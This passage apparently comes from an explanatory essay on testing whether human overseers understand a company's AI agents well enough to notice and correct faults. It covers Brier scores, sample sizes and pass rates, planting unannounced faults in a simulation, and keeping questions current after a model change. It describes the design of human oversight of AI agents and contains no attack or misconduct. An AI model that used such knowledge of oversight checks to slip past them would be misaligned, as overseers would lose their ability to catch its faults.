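| Brier score | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The person who overrates her understanding does much worse than someone who answers 50% to every question, even though she knows the cause of the fault and gets two of the five questions right. The company would probably be safer with the person who admits to guessing, who will ask for help.

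Five questions are too few to judge an overseer, however. Someone who answers by tossing a coin gets all five right one time in 32, and an overseer who is right 80% of the time does so only about one time in three. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 15, the person tossing a coin passes 2% of the time and the overseer 80%. The company could collect 20 questions over several months. It should also ask for a sentence of reasoning with each answer, since a right answer for the wrong reason won't help her next time.

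The overseer could take the test once alone and once with her AI investigator. The company could compare her second score with that of a clerk who uses the same investigator.

The test would not show whether she can notice a change on her own, because every question tells her what has changed. In the bad week nobody told her. She might answer all 20 questions correctly and still take days to notice a moved deadline. To test that, the company would have to plant a fault in a simulation without warning her and time how long she takes to find it.

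The questions also cover only changes the engineer thought of. Before the bad week, perhaps no one would have asked how a shorter deadline affects order-book checks. A second engineer from another part of the company might think of different questions, but both could overlook the same changes.

The sugar factory experiments suggest that some people can do more than they can put into words, and a written test would underrate them. It could also overrate someone who forecasts well but can't find a good correction herself, because she only has to predict the effects of changes described in the questions. Half an hour in charge of a simulated branch would be a fairer test of both.

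The company also has to keep updating the questions. If overseers' pay depends on the test, they will practise on old questions and become more like LOOK-UP. If the company moves its agents to a new AI model in June, answers that were correct in March may now be wrong, so a good score in March is weak evidence of how well she understands the agents now.
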